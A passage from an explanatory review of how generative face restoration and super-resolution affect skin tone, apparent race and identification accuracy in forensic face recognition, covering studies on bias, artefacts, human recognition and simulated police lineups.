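Lighter skin has a higher angle. With b* = 20, a lightness of 70 gives 45 degrees and a lightness of 40 gives about −27. If a person whose skin has a lightness of 70 steps into shade and the recorded lightness drops to 50, the angle falls to zero, although the skin is the same. *True to Tone?* (2026), which measured how well software copies skin colour from photographs to virtual characters, warns that most such photographs have no colour calibration. It also found consistently larger colour errors for darker skin. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried the angle on FairFace, found it inconsistent, and went back to race labels.

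The angle also does not measure how red the skin is, which researchers can capture with a separate hue angle. Using hue angle and lightness, *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) found that newer versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion gave people with stigmatised identities darker and less red skin, so image generators do not always err towards lighter skin.

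Colour measures can miss a change in apparent skin tone after super-resolution, because an output that passes the downscaling check has nearly the same average colour as the original in every block. If the program turns a dark-skinned man in bright light into a pale man in shadow, the measured colour of his cheek may barely change. Comparing human ratings of the original photograph and the output is therefore a better test.

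### Tests on newer models

Few studies have tested current face restorers by measured skin tone. Ohayon and colleagues tested GFPGAN, CodeFormer and several diffusion methods on celebrity photographs. They used an image editor to make young Asian, old Asian, young non-Asian and old non-Asian versions of each photograph. The restorers did best on the young non-Asian faces. Most were about equally bad at preserving the combined age and ethnicity label of old Asian and old non-Asian faces, but the full range of outputs showed a disadvantage for the old Asian faces. The test faces were artificial, and the image editor may have introduced stereotypes.

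The closest test by skin type is of image compression, in which one network encodes an image in very few bits and another reconstructs it. Like a super-resolution model, the second network has to fill in missing detail. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such models on faces of 64 by 64 pixels. At low bit rates, African faces came out with lighter skin, while other groups changed much less. PSNR and SSIM were nearly identical for all groups, so they did not reveal this difference. Diffusion models had the largest skin-type bias and the adversarial model the smallest, but the order was reversed for eye shape.

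Qiu and colleagues also asked people to label the images. At the most extreme setting, people's ability to recognise the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%, confirming the lightening. That setting leaves only about 82 bits for the whole face, far less than a 16 by 16 colour image contains, so the 32% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary super-resolution.

The classifier's accuracy fell further than people's did. The team found one reason: blurring a real photograph was enough to make the software assign many of the darkest faces to a much lighter type. This affected more than 30% of African faces, compared with at most 6% in other groups. Software also judged the UnfairFace outputs, which were often blurry, so some of the apparent changes of race may be errors by the classifier.

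General-purpose image editors can also lighten skin. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong et al., 2026) tested three recent editors on 84 portraits with 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned skin. AI judges rated the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of the 5,040 results. The rates were 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. Human raters also found a difference between groups, but saw a much smaller effect. On a scale where 3 means no change, their average score for each editor was about 3.2, compared with about 3.5 to 3.6 from the AI judges. The editors also changed the pictures in other ways, so a request to sharpen a face might lighten the skin less.

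The editor that most often changed people's race did so far less when the instruction included a written description of the person's features. An investigator trying to identify an unknown suspect would have to guess those features from the blurred image, and the editor would then draw the guess as if it were part of the evidence.

### Recognition errors on poor images

A program that changes a person's apparent race in a picture can lead the public or the police to look for someone of the wrong race. Face recognition can cause a separate harm by making more errors for some groups than for others, even on unaltered pictures.

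Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, studied this with 50,000 artificial faces, which they generated with StyleGAN3 and labelled by race and gender using software. For each trial they drew a gallery of 167 faces that roughly matched the US population, then searched it with 167 probes, of which 83 had a true mate in the gallery and 84 did not. They ran the searches with ArcFace, a widely used open-source recognition model, varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time, and repeated the experiment 256 times.

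Missed matches increased as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and became rarer as the images deteriorated. Their peak rate was about one-twentieth of the peak rate of missed matches. Both trends occur because degradation lowers all the similarity scores, so fewer strangers and fewer true mates pass a fixed threshold.

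False matches were more common for Black people, particularly Black women, and white men often had the fewest. As image quality fell, these gaps narrowed, but the gaps in missed matches widened, with women and Black and Asian people missed more often. A search of poor footage with a fixed threshold would therefore most often miss people from these groups when they are in the gallery.

Cuellar and colleagues' experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that face recognition is still much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions. Their gallery held 167 faces, while police galleries may hold millions. When the person in a probe image was also in the gallery, the probe was a degraded copy of the gallery picture, which is easier to match than a different photograph of the same person. Only 5% of the generated faces were Black, and the team used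 a setting that moves faces towards the average, which Maluleke and colleagues had found to reduce the share of Black faces. If the setting also makes the remaining Black faces more alike, it would inflate their false matches.

A larger study suggests that this concern is justified. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups for the Netherlands Forensic Institute. With one image generator, 70% of the West African candidates were too similar to another person to use, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Switching to another generator roughly halved the measured bias in the strength of evidence. Geradts therefore checked the results on real faces, where the direction of the bias was broadly the same but its size varied. In two sets of real photographs, the false match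 rate for white faces was 0.13 to 0.17 times the average. The highest rates were 1.7 times the average, for Indian faces in one set, and 1.6 times, for African faces in the other.

Geradts found almost no difference between groups on artificial passport photographs, but large differences on simulated surveillance images. There, false matches were two to three times as common as average among people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry, and very rare among Europeans. Cuellar and colleagues found that gaps in false matches shrank as image quality fell, but the two studies set their thresholds differently. Cuellar and colleagues kept one threshold throughout, while Geradts chose a new one for each type of image so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would always pass. An agency that lowers its threshold to get more results from poor footage should expect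 something closer to Geradts's pattern.

The same bias can distort evidence in court. Forensic examiners may convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if the pictures show the same person than if they show different people. When Geradts used one conversion for everyone, it overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces and understated it for Northern European ones, a difference of more than fivefold between the two groups. Neither study restored the faces before comparing them, so it is still unknown whether restoration would narrow or widen these gaps.

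### Whether balanced training data is a cure

DDRM's drop from 68% to 36% suggests that balanced training data reduces changes of apparent race. Balancing changes the probabilities the program starts with, but it doesn't add the information missing from the image about which group the person belongs to. In the example with groups A and B, a program that draws faces at random after balanced training would output an A face half the time. Accuracy would then be the same for both groups, but 50 results would be correct instead of 68.

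The result also depends on how developers balance the training data. Qiu and colleagues found that one racially balanced training set reduced the lightening of African faces at moderate compression, while training on FairFace did not help and sometimes made it worse. Training only on African faces still left some lightening, perhaps because few of them had the darkest skin type. Training only on the darkest type brought the colours closest to the originals. Including equal numbers of each race therefore doesn't guarantee that every skin tone is well represented, and sorting photographs by tone requires labels that most large collections lack.

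Retraining the enlargement program does not fix errors that arise in the recognition system. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) reports better combinations of accuracy and fairness when developers balance a recogniser's training photographs along a continuous scale instead of by race category. Training on small faces improves accuracy but, according to *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), does not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Geradts likewise found newer recognisers more accurate but no fairer.

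Adjusting the scores was more promising. Geradts compared each probe with 600 other faces and rescaled its scores according to the 100 highest, so that a face resembling many strangers needed a higher raw score to count as a match. This requires no race labels. On simulated video, it cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group false match rates from 33 to 12 and missed matches from 53% to 30%. However, when Geradts applied the adjustment to real surveillance images and converted the scores with a formula fitted to artificial faces, 4% to 7% of comparisons between different people produced evidence that they were the same person.

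## Artefacts on restored faces, and whether people recognise them

Even if a restored face has the right skin tone and apparent race, its eyes, mouth or skin may no longer look like those of the person photographed. How much this matters depends partly on whether people can still recognise the face. Velan and colleagues tested this by asking volunteers to name celebrities from very small pictures, which the team had enlarged with either generative super-resolution or ordinary interpolation.

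### Thirty celebrities at 20 or 32 pixels

The team took sharp frontal photographs of 30 celebrities, including Angela Merkel, Brad Pitt and Barack Obama. They shrank 14 of the faces to 20 by 20 pixels and the other 16 to 32 by 32, then enlarged each one eightfold, once by bicubic interpolation and once with a neural network. They used SRFlow for the smaller faces, which learns the range of sharp faces that could have produced a small one and draws a face from that range. They used GLEAN for the larger ones, the one-pass method that feeds features of the small image into a pretrained generator.

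Volunteers saw the faces in an online form and typed the name of anyone they recognised, with no time limit. The form had two versions, and a face that was super-resolved in one was interpolated in the other, so nobody saw the same celebrity twice. The team received 135 responses and discarded nine that named fewer than half the faces, mostly because the answers were blank or jokes. That left 96 responses to one version and 30 to the other.

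The gain from super-resolution is the share of people who recognised the super-resolved face minus the share who recognised the interpolated one. The average gain was −0.0093, less than one percentage point in favour of interpolation, but the gain for individual faces ranged from +0.32 for Bruce Willis to −0.25 for Hillary Clinton.

| Face | Method and input size | Gain | The super-resolved face |
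|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Willis | SRFlow, 20 pixels | +0.32 | Close to the original, except for the mouth |
| Hillary Clinton | SRFlow, 20 pixels | −0.25 | Many artefacts, and a younger appearance |
| Morgan Freeman | GLEAN, 32 pixels | −0.20 | Visible artefacts |
| Tommy Lee Jones | GLEAN, 32 pixels | −0.14 | Good quality, but differently shaped eyes and mouth |

Velan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.4586 for the gains. That can't be right, because the gains lie between −0.25 and +0.32, and a standard deviation can't exceed half the width of the range, here 0.285. The range is the better guide to how much the results varied.

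The gains for single faces are also uncertain, because each comes from comparing 96 people with 30 others. For a face that half of people recognise, chance could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction, and one or two faces in 30 would exceed that. The average gain is more dependable, because if one group happened to know more celebrities, the gain would rise for half the faces and fall for the other half.

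Three of the four authors worked for Amped Software, which sells forensic image software. Velan and colleagues stressed on the company's blog that none of its products contained AI super-resolution, so the finding that the technique brought no overall advantage suited their employer. The study's design shows no sign of bias towards that result, and the blog also mentions that super-resolution made Emmanuel Macron's face much easier to recognise.

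Image quality scores were poor predictors of whether people recognised a face. Super-resolution barely improved PSNR and SSIM, or even lowered them. It clearly raised scores on a version of SSIM that tolerates small shifts and rotations, but people did not recognise the super-resolved faces more often.

Naming a celebrity is also a different task from comparing two strangers. The volunteers had seen these faces many times, in different lighting and from different angles, and could recognise them from an overall impression. The experiment is therefore most relevant to public appeals, where the police hope someone who knows the person will see the picture. Even in those cases, real footage would also have noise, motion blur and compression, which the shrunken photographs lacked.

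### Kinds of artefact

The most obvious artefacts are distorted regions, such as Willis's mouth. They often affect the mouth and eyes, where a small error is easy to see. *DynFaceRestore* (2025), which presents a newer diffusion method, still reports artefacts in both places.

Smoothing is less obvious because the result can look attractive. Clinton's face lost signs of age, which probably made her harder to recognise. Velan and colleagues compare this to heavy makeup. They cite a 2010 experiment in which light makeup made faces slightly easier to recognise and heavy makeup made them much harder to recognise, perhaps because it hid distinctive features. *HonestFace* (2025) reports that over-smoothing also affects FaceMe, a recent diffusion restorer.

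Smoothing can remove moles, scars and freckles. In *IConFace*, Niu, Zhang and Qing (2026) measured how often such marks survive restoration, using 167 marks that human checkers had confirmed in both the true photograph and another photograph of the same person. Their program, which can use up to three other photographs of the person as a guide, preserved 160 of the marks (95.8%). The next best method preserved 92.2%.

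An investigator with an unknown face has no such photographs, and supplying pictures of a suspect could be worse than supplying none, because the suspect's moles could appear on a stranger's face. When Niu and colleagues tested the same faces with much more severe degradation, the average similarity between the outputs and the guide photographs fell only from 0.688 to 0.682, so the likeness must have come largely from those photographs.

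Other artefacts change the shape or colour of a feature without making it look wrong. Jones's restored face seems fine on its own, but comparing it with the original shows that the eyes and mouth have changed. Velan and colleagues suspect that the networks replaced unusual features with more standard ones. *HonestFace* also describes two recent restorers that altered eye or skin colour.

Finally, a restorer can add a convincing feature with no basis in the input. For example, PSFRGAN, an older adversarial restorer, gave teeth to a person whose mouth was closed. *HalluGen* (2025) draws a similar distinction for brain scans, between errors that distort an existing structure and errors that introduce a plausible new one. Lost marks need a separate category because nothing in the output shows where the mark used to be.

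### How GFPGAN restores a face

*Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces GFPGAN, which was designed to avoid the loss of likeness seen in latent search. GFPGAN combines StyleGAN2, a pretrained face generator, with measurements from the damaged photograph.

A network first removes as much of the blur, noise and compression artefacts as it can. It outputs a code for the face closest to the input among those StyleGAN2 can generate, and a set of maps showing, at several scales, what the input contains at each position.

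StyleGAN2 then starts to build the face from the code, in layers that run from coarse to fine. Each layer produces features, which are grids of numbers describing the face so far. GFPGAN splits these features into two parts, F₀ and F₁, and changes only one of them:

output features = [F₀, α × F₁ + β]

The program calculates α and β from the input maps separately for each position, so the photograph can strengthen, weaken or shift what the generator has drawn there. F₀ passes through unchanged, which keeps the face realistic. The process takes a single pass, without PULSE's search.

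Like SRGAN, GFPGAN was trained with an adversarial network and a penalty for differences from the true photograph. Its training also used separate networks to score the realism of the left eye, the right eye and the mouth. To discourage changes of identity, a further penalty applied to differences between the ArcFace embeddings of the output and the true photograph.

Wang and colleagues tested the program on 3,000 artificially degraded celebrity photographs. They measured how well it preserved identity by the angle between the ArcFace embeddings of each restored face and the undegraded original, where a smaller angle means a closer match.

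| Image compared with the true photograph | Average angle |
|---|---|
| Degraded input, unrestored | 47.9° |
| PULSE | 69.6° |
| GFPGAN | 34.6° |
| GFPGAN without the input maps | 74.8° |
| GFPGAN without the pretrained generator | 35.0° |

An angle of 34.6 degrees corresponds to a similarity score of 0.82, and 74.8 degrees to 0.26. Without the input maps, GFPGAN produced a face much less like the real person than the unrestored face was. Removing the pretrained generator hardly reduced the likeness. The generator therefore makes the face look better but contributes little to the likeness, which comes mainly from the photograph. The angles may overstate how well GFPGAN preserves identity, because the recognition model used to measure them was also used to train it.

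The maps add little when the photograph contains little information. Wang and colleagues report that severe degradation in real images leaves GFPGAN's facial details "twisted with artifacts", and that faces turned far from the camera look unnatural. They attribute both failures to differences between the training images and real ones. They trained GFPGAN on photographs 512 pixels across, which they had shrunk by at most a factor of eight, to 64 pixels. Velan's smallest faces were less than a third of that width.

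GFPGAN adds colour as well as detail to grey images. Wang and colleagues found that the skin colour could be wrong, because a grey image doesn't contain enough information to determine it. Many surveillance cameras record without colour at night, so a witness or police officer could easily mistake an invented skin tone for one the camera recorded.

### Why convincing artefacts are more dangerous

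Viewers can see that a restored face is unreliable when its mouth is twisted, but not when the mouth looks realistic and is the wrong shape. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a guidance document for facial examiners that reproduces GFPGAN's failures, describes the less obvious artefacts as "subtle and compelling".

These artefacts are especially harmful to the work of trained examiners. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), examiners learn to compare individual features rather than rely on their overall impression of a face. *Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (2026) describes this feature-by-feature analysis as the internationally preferred method. It works well on a good photograph, but on a restored face the examiner may be comparing the suspect's features with ones the program made up.

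Suppose that one person in 100 has a mole at a certain spot on the cheek, and that an examiner finds one there on both the suspect and the restored face. If the camera recorded the mole, finding it is 100 times as probable when the picture shows the suspect as when it shows a random stranger, so the likelihood ratio is 100. Now suppose the camera recorded nothing at that spot, and the program adds a mole there to one face in 100, whoever the person is. The restored face is then equally likely to have the mole whether the picture shows the suspect or a stranger. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the mole is worthless as evidence, although it looks the same to the examiner.

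If restoration removes a real mole from the culprit's face, an examiner may make the opposite mistake and rule out the right person. In both cases, the examiner can follow the correct procedure and still be misled, unless the original picture is available and the examiner checks it.

People are also bad at noticing artificial faces. Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, asked people to distinguish them from real ones. BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* reports that ordinary participants were right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, were right 57.3% of the time. Dunn and colleagues found that artificial faces were more average than real ones, which fits Velan's suspicion that restorers remove distinctive features.

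Training may help a little. In another experiment, people took a short course on which flaws to look for. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports that super-recognisers then identified 64% of the artificial faces and other participants 51%. The faces in both experiments were entirely artificial. A restored face mixes real and invented features, so a viewer who knew that a program had altered it would still not know which features to ignore.

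### Comparing strangers

Matching two photographs of a stranger is hard even without restoration. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* puts the usual error rate at 10% to 20% in ideal conditions, even among professionals. The full results of the mugshot experiment by Merino and colleagues show how much worse people do at this as one of the photographs gets smaller.

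The participants, who had no training, saw 320 pairs, half showing the same person and half two different people. The team chose difficult pairs, like those a search system might return, and enlarged the shrunken pictures with bicubic interpolation. Participants had up to 15 seconds per pair and could answer yes, probably yes, unsure, probably not or no. The team also ran ArcFace on the same pairs.

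| Pixels between the pupils | People right, same person | People right, different people | People's average confidence | ArcFace right, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

"Unsure" appears to count as a wrong answer, which helps pull the lowest accuracy figures below the 50% expected from guessing. The confidence scores help to correct for this, because Merino and colleagues counted a definite answer as 100% confidence, a "probably" as 50% and an "unsure" as zero. Average confidence at 5 pixels was 70.7%, so at most 29.3% of the answers can have been "unsure". People therefore committed to an answer at least 70.7% of the time. They were right in 35.9% of all cases, so at most 51% of their committed answers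 were correct, which is no better than about chance.

ArcFace was right on 95.3% of the pairs at 10 pixels, so the small pictures still contained a good deal of information about identity that people couldn't use. A restorer might in principle make that information visible to them, but Velan's results suggest that this doesn't happen reliably, at least for famous faces and the two networks tested.

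Familiarity also makes faces much easier to recognise at low resolution. More than half the volunteers named 10 of the 14 celebrities when the faces were 20 pixels wide. Going by average proportions, a face that size has at most about 9 pixels between the pupils.

Training doesn't remove the limit either. Merino and colleagues summarise an experiment by Norell and colleagues, in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance stills. The experts were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best stills, but only 45% to 54% with the worst. They also became less certain as the quality fell, whereas the confidence of Merino's untrained participants barely changed between 30 and 10 pixels. Restoration could make experts less cautious, because a poor still would look like a good one. No experiment seems to have tested trained examiners on faces restored by generative methods.

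*Human identification at a distance* (Calleja, 2016) tested an older, non-generative restoration method on surveillance images of strangers. Fifty people compared 120 pairs of faces. Each pair contained a passport-quality photograph and either another good photograph, a surveillance image or a restored surveillance image. People were slowest, least accurate and least confident with the restored images, although the method had improved the performance of face recognition software. Calleja had few restored images, which may have affected the result. Still, the study shows that a method that helps software may not help a human reviewer, and that restoration doesn't always make people overconfident.

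Combining several real pictures has worked better. *Enhancing CCTV* averaged multiple pixelated images of the same person and tested the results on 88 people, a smartphone application and a commercial search system used in forensic work. Averaging substantially improved recognition in all three experiments. It adds no detail learned from other people's faces, but it requires several images already known to show the same person.

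## Restored faces in simulated police lineups

Restoring a face might help a face recognition system even when it doesn't help people compare strangers. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, designed a test that can measure this by having the system pick one person out of six.

### How the lineup test works

In a traditional police lineup, an eyewitness sees the suspect among five similar-looking people. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) gave face recognition systems a version of this task. Each test starts with a photograph, called the probe, which may show a person at an angle, in poor light or in sunglasses. A program searches a large collection for the five other people whose embeddings are most similar to the probe's, then adds a different photograph of the person in the probe. The system passes if this true match gets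 a higher similarity score than all five lookalikes. Guessing would succeed one time in six, or 16.7%.

In a simulated lineup, the system passes if the true match scores higher than every lookalike, however high or low the scores are. Suppose the true match scores 0.48 and the closest lookalike 0.45, so the system passes. If restoration raises the true match to 0.55 and the lookalike to 0.58, the system fails, even though the probe now resembles the right person more.

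Norman and colleagues tested ArcFace and FaceNet, a recognition system from 2015, on CASIA-WebFace, about 450,000 web photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. ArcFace was right in 82.7% of the lineups and FaceNet in 73.1%, compared with reported accuracies of 95% to 99% on earlier tests. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of lookalikes. On artificial faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when they replaced the closest lookalikes with less similar ones. Lineup accuracy therefore doesn't predict how well a police search will work, but comparing the same lineups before and after restoration can show whether restoration helps.

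Lookalikes found by a program are harder to reject than those people notice. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification*, measured an average ArcFace similarity of 0.71 between two good photographs of the same person, 0.15 between celebrity lookalikes from a magazine article, and 0.04 between strangers of the same race and gender. A program that searches thousands of faces for the nearest embeddings will usually find closer lookalikes than a magazine editor would, so a small change to the probe may be enough to rank the wrong person first.

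Difficult probes lowered accuracy further. For probes that combined dark glasses or a mask with a turned head and low light, ArcFace's accuracy on the artificial faces fell from 95.6% to 88.4%, and FaceNet's fell to 63.1%. On unobstructed faces, FaceNet was right more often for white people (81.0%) than for Black people (76.0%) or other groups (74.1%), while ArcFace's results for the three groups were within about one percentage point of each other.

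Every lineup includes the person in the probe, so the test can't measure how strongly a system would match an innocent lookalike when that person isn't in the gallery, as can easily happen in a police search.

### Enhancement tests from 2024

Norman and Farid (2024), in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, asked whether enhancement could repair degraded faces without changing their identity. According to Biometric Update's *New international standard covers forensic biometrics in lab and field environments*, they used 12 adversarial and diffusion methods to enlarge real and artificial faces or remove motion or lens blur, then tested the results with ArcFace and FaceNet. Cooper and Farid cite the study when they describe the features of an AI-enhanced surveillance photo as almost entirely hallucinated.

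Biometric Update also quotes a conclusion that restored images "do not significantly improve" recognition. That sentence comes word for word from the abstract of a different paper, *The Effects of AI-Driven Face Restoration on Forensic Face Recognition* (Yang, Li and Zeng, 2024), so it isn't evidence of what Norman and Farid found.

Yang and colleagues blurred sharp photographs of 50 men and 50 women at two strengths and restored them with four tools, including the commercial programs Topaz Photo AI and HitPaw Photo Enhancer. Three recognition systems, from Baidu, Ali Cloud and ArcSoft, then compared each blurred or restored face with the sharp original and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores for two of the systems. Of the four tools, Topaz Photo AI scored highest in every row.

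| Recognition system and blur | Blurred face | Best restoration tool | Worst restoration tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, moderate blur | 98.4 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Baidu, severe blur | 95.3 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| Ali Cloud, moderate blur | 96.3 | 94.6 | 92.3 |
| Ali Cloud, severe blur | 89.8 | 86.2 | 82.4 |

All four tools lowered the average score at both strengths of blur and on both systems, so the abstract's wording is too mild. The losses were larger for severely blurred faces, the ones an investigator would most want help with. Restoration also made the results less predictable. For severely blurred faces, the standard deviation of Baidu's scores rose from 1.4 to between 6.0 and 7.3, so some faces must have lost much more than the average.

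However, the study did not compare images of different people with each other. If restoration lowered strangers' scores even more than those of true matches, it could still make identification easier, and a lineup would show whether it does. The comparisons were also unusually easy because each probe was a copy of the picture it had to match, as in Cuellar and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues conclude that restoration has a positive role in forensic identification, but their figures don't support this for recognition software, and they did not test whether restoration helps human examiners.

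### Correcting pose and restoring detail

In its next experiment, in December 2025, the Berkeley group used lineups again to test three programs that alter the probe. CFR-GAN and NextFace correct the pose, so that a face turned to one side appears to look at the camera, as in a mugshot. CodeFormer restores fine detail without changing the pose.

CFR-GAN is an adversarial method that rotates a face to the front and fills in parts hidden by objects such as masks. Ju, Lee and colleagues reported in *Complete Face Recovery GAN* (2022) that it improved face recognition. NextFace builds a three-dimensional model of the head and can then show it from the front. *Towards High Fidelity Monocular Face Reconstruction with Rich Reflectance* (2021) describes the method behind it, in which a network uses a single photograph to estimate the head's position, its shape and how its skin reflects light. Developers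 train the network using ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light. Pose correction also adds invented detail, because a photograph taken from one side doesn't show the far cheek.

Applying either program to every probe made recognition worse:

| Treatment | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 76.9% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25% |

After faces were processed with NextFace, FaceNet's accuracy was not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing. For these lineups, the CFR-GAN results contradict the improvement that Ju and colleagues reported. A recognition system trained on many photographs of turned heads may recognize a face better from the original angle than after another program has partly made it up.

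CodeFormer learns its codebook from sharp faces. In the first stage of training, a network converts each FFHQ photograph into 256 lists of numbers, one for each position in CodeFormer's grid, and replaces each list with the closest code. A decoder then rebuilds the photograph from the codes. Training adjusts the network, the codes and the decoder until the rebuilt faces look like the originals. Choosing one of 1,024 codes takes 10 bits, so the 256 codes for a face take 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes, compared with 786,432 bytes for the uncompressed photograph. The decoder can rebuild a convincing face from so little data because it has learned what faces usually look like.

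In the second stage, the program receives damaged copies of the photographs and has to predict the codes of the sharp originals. Zhou and colleagues found that choosing the closest code often fails, because damage shifts the numbers towards those of neighbouring codes. CodeFormer instead estimates how likely each code is with a transformer, a network in which every position can draw on all the others. It can use a visible eye, for example, to help reconstruct the other. But where a blurred patch of cheek could be either plain skin or a small scar, it will tend to choose plain skin, which is more common in the training photographs.

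The third stage adds the setting for mixing the damaged input back in, which Zhou and colleagues call w:

new features = F + w × (α × F + β)

Here F is the decoder's features, and the program calculates α and β from F and the features of the damaged photograph. The decoder uses only the predicted codes at w = 0, and the input has its full influence at w = 1. The default is 0.5. CodeFormer's training penalises wrong codes and differences from the true photograph, but unlike GFPGAN's, it doesn't penalise changes to the face's ArcFace embedding. An output could therefore look very close to the original and still move towards one of the lookalikes.

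### Restoring only the lineups likely to fail

The Berkeley researchers then combined CFR-GAN with CodeFormer. In an expanded run, which included 256,562 lineups for FaceNet, they first applied the combination to every probe. ArcFace's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.8%, and FaceNet's from 73.0% to 68.7%.

Restoration corrected 31.9% of the lineups that ArcFace had failed and 42.1% of those that FaceNet had failed. It still did more harm than good overall, because most lineups had been right to begin with and restoration made many of them wrong, including 21.5% of FaceNet's successful lineups. If it were possible to restore only the failed lineups, FaceNet's accuracy would rise to 84.4%.

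An investigator doesn't know which searches have failed, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict failures from the probe. It uses 768 numbers from a general-purpose image model and 42 measurements of properties such as brightness, sharpness, noise and head angle. The classifier combines 20 smaller models, half tuned to avoid false alarms and half to catch as many failures as possible. It takes the geometric mean of their outputs, which gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, which is below the 0.42 needed to flag a lineup.

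Of the lineups the classifier flagged, 91.6% had failed (its precision), but it flagged only 51.8% of all failures (its recall). The researchers restored the flagged probes and ran ArcFace again.

| Result after restoration | Real failures (3,178) | Successes flagged by mistake (292) |
|---|---|---|
| Became correct | 221 | n/a |
| True match rose in rank but was still not first | 656 | n/a |
| No change in rank | 1,977 | 260 |
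| True match fell in rank | 324 | 31 |

Restoration fixed 221 lineups and spoiled 31, for a net gain of 190. The researchers describe this as a favourable balance of risk and reward, which is true for these lineups, but the overall gain in accuracy is small. The classifier found 3,178 failures at a recall of 51.8%, which implies about 6,135 failures in all. If roughly one lineup in ten failed, as in the main runs, the test contained nearly 60,000 lineups, and selective restoration raised accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

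Even that gain depends on how common failures were in the test. Restoration fixed 7.0% of the flagged failures but spoiled 10.6% of the flagged successes, so it helps overall only if at least three in five flagged lineups are real failures. The researchers had changed the balance of failures and successes in the classifier's training data. If the test data was also rebalanced, so that half of its lineups were failures, the 292 false alarms would come from about 6,135 successful lineups, a rate of 4.8%. Among 1,000 ordinary lineups, of which about 103 fail, the classifier would then flag 53 failures and 43 successes. Restoration would fix about four lineups and spoil between four and five, leaving no net benefit.

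The classifier may also flag the wrong failures. Restoration corrected 31.9% of all ArcFace failures in the expanded run, but only 7.0% of those the classifier flagged, possibly because the most obvious failures come from pictures that contain too little information to restore. If the two figures are comparable, restoration would have corrected nearly 60% of the failures the classifier missed. A more useful classifier would predict whether restoration will help, rather than whether recognition will fail without it.

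Some of the paper's other statements are hard to reconcile with these results. It reports that the combined method increased overall accuracy over the unrestored baseline, yet restoring every probe reduced accuracy for both systems. The increase may refer only to selected lineups, or to a comparison with another treatment. The paper also reports that 60% of successful lineups fail when treated, which can't be true of the combined method in the expanded run. If 60% of ArcFace's successes had failed, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46%, even if restoration had corrected every original failure. Its reported accuracy of 77.8% implies that about 17% of the successes failed. The 60% figure would fit NextFace better.

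Some lineups may have been corrected by chance, not because restoration recovered something about the person. Any change to a probe shifts its similarity scores a little, and where the true match was a close second, a random shift will sometimes put it first. Making a neutral change to the same flagged probes, such as a slight crop, would show how many of the 221 corrections would have happened without restoration.

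The classifier was also trained on ArcFace's failures, so an agency with a different recognition system would have to retrain it. The researchers warn that web photographs of celebrities may not represent surveillance footage, with its heavy compression and motion blur. In *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024) found that CodeFormer raised automatic image-quality scores for surveillance video but made the likelihood ratios less reliable.

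## Restoration before face recognition: gains on artificial blur, losses on real footage

Restoring every probe made recognition worse in the Berkeley lineups, and *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) warns agencies against applying such tools blindly. Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bradford or Dubai Police, reached nearly the opposite conclusion the same year. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that restoration raised recognition of damaged faces from 29.1% to 84.5%, which is among the strongest published results in favour of restoring a face before matching it.

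### An image editor as a forensic tool

The team used Flux.1 Kontext Dev, a general-purpose diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. An encoder first compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels in the damaged picture from 192 colour values to 16 numbers. The diffusion model works on these numbers, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

To adapt the model to faces, the team added Facezoom, a small set of extra weights of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation):

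W = W₀ + 0.8 × B × A

W₀ is one of the model's original grids of weights, which training does not change. B is a grid with 64 columns, and A is a grid with 64 rows. If W₀ is 3,000 by 3,000, it holds 9 million weights, while B and A together hold only 384,000, so an adapter takes little compute to train.

The instruction asked for a sharp, professional forensic portrait that preserved the person's identity. The model took 20 steps to produce it. At each step it predicted the noise to remove twice, once guided by the instruction and a summary of the picture and once without guidance, and then exaggerated the difference:

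noise removed = 3.8 × guided prediction − 2.8 × unguided prediction

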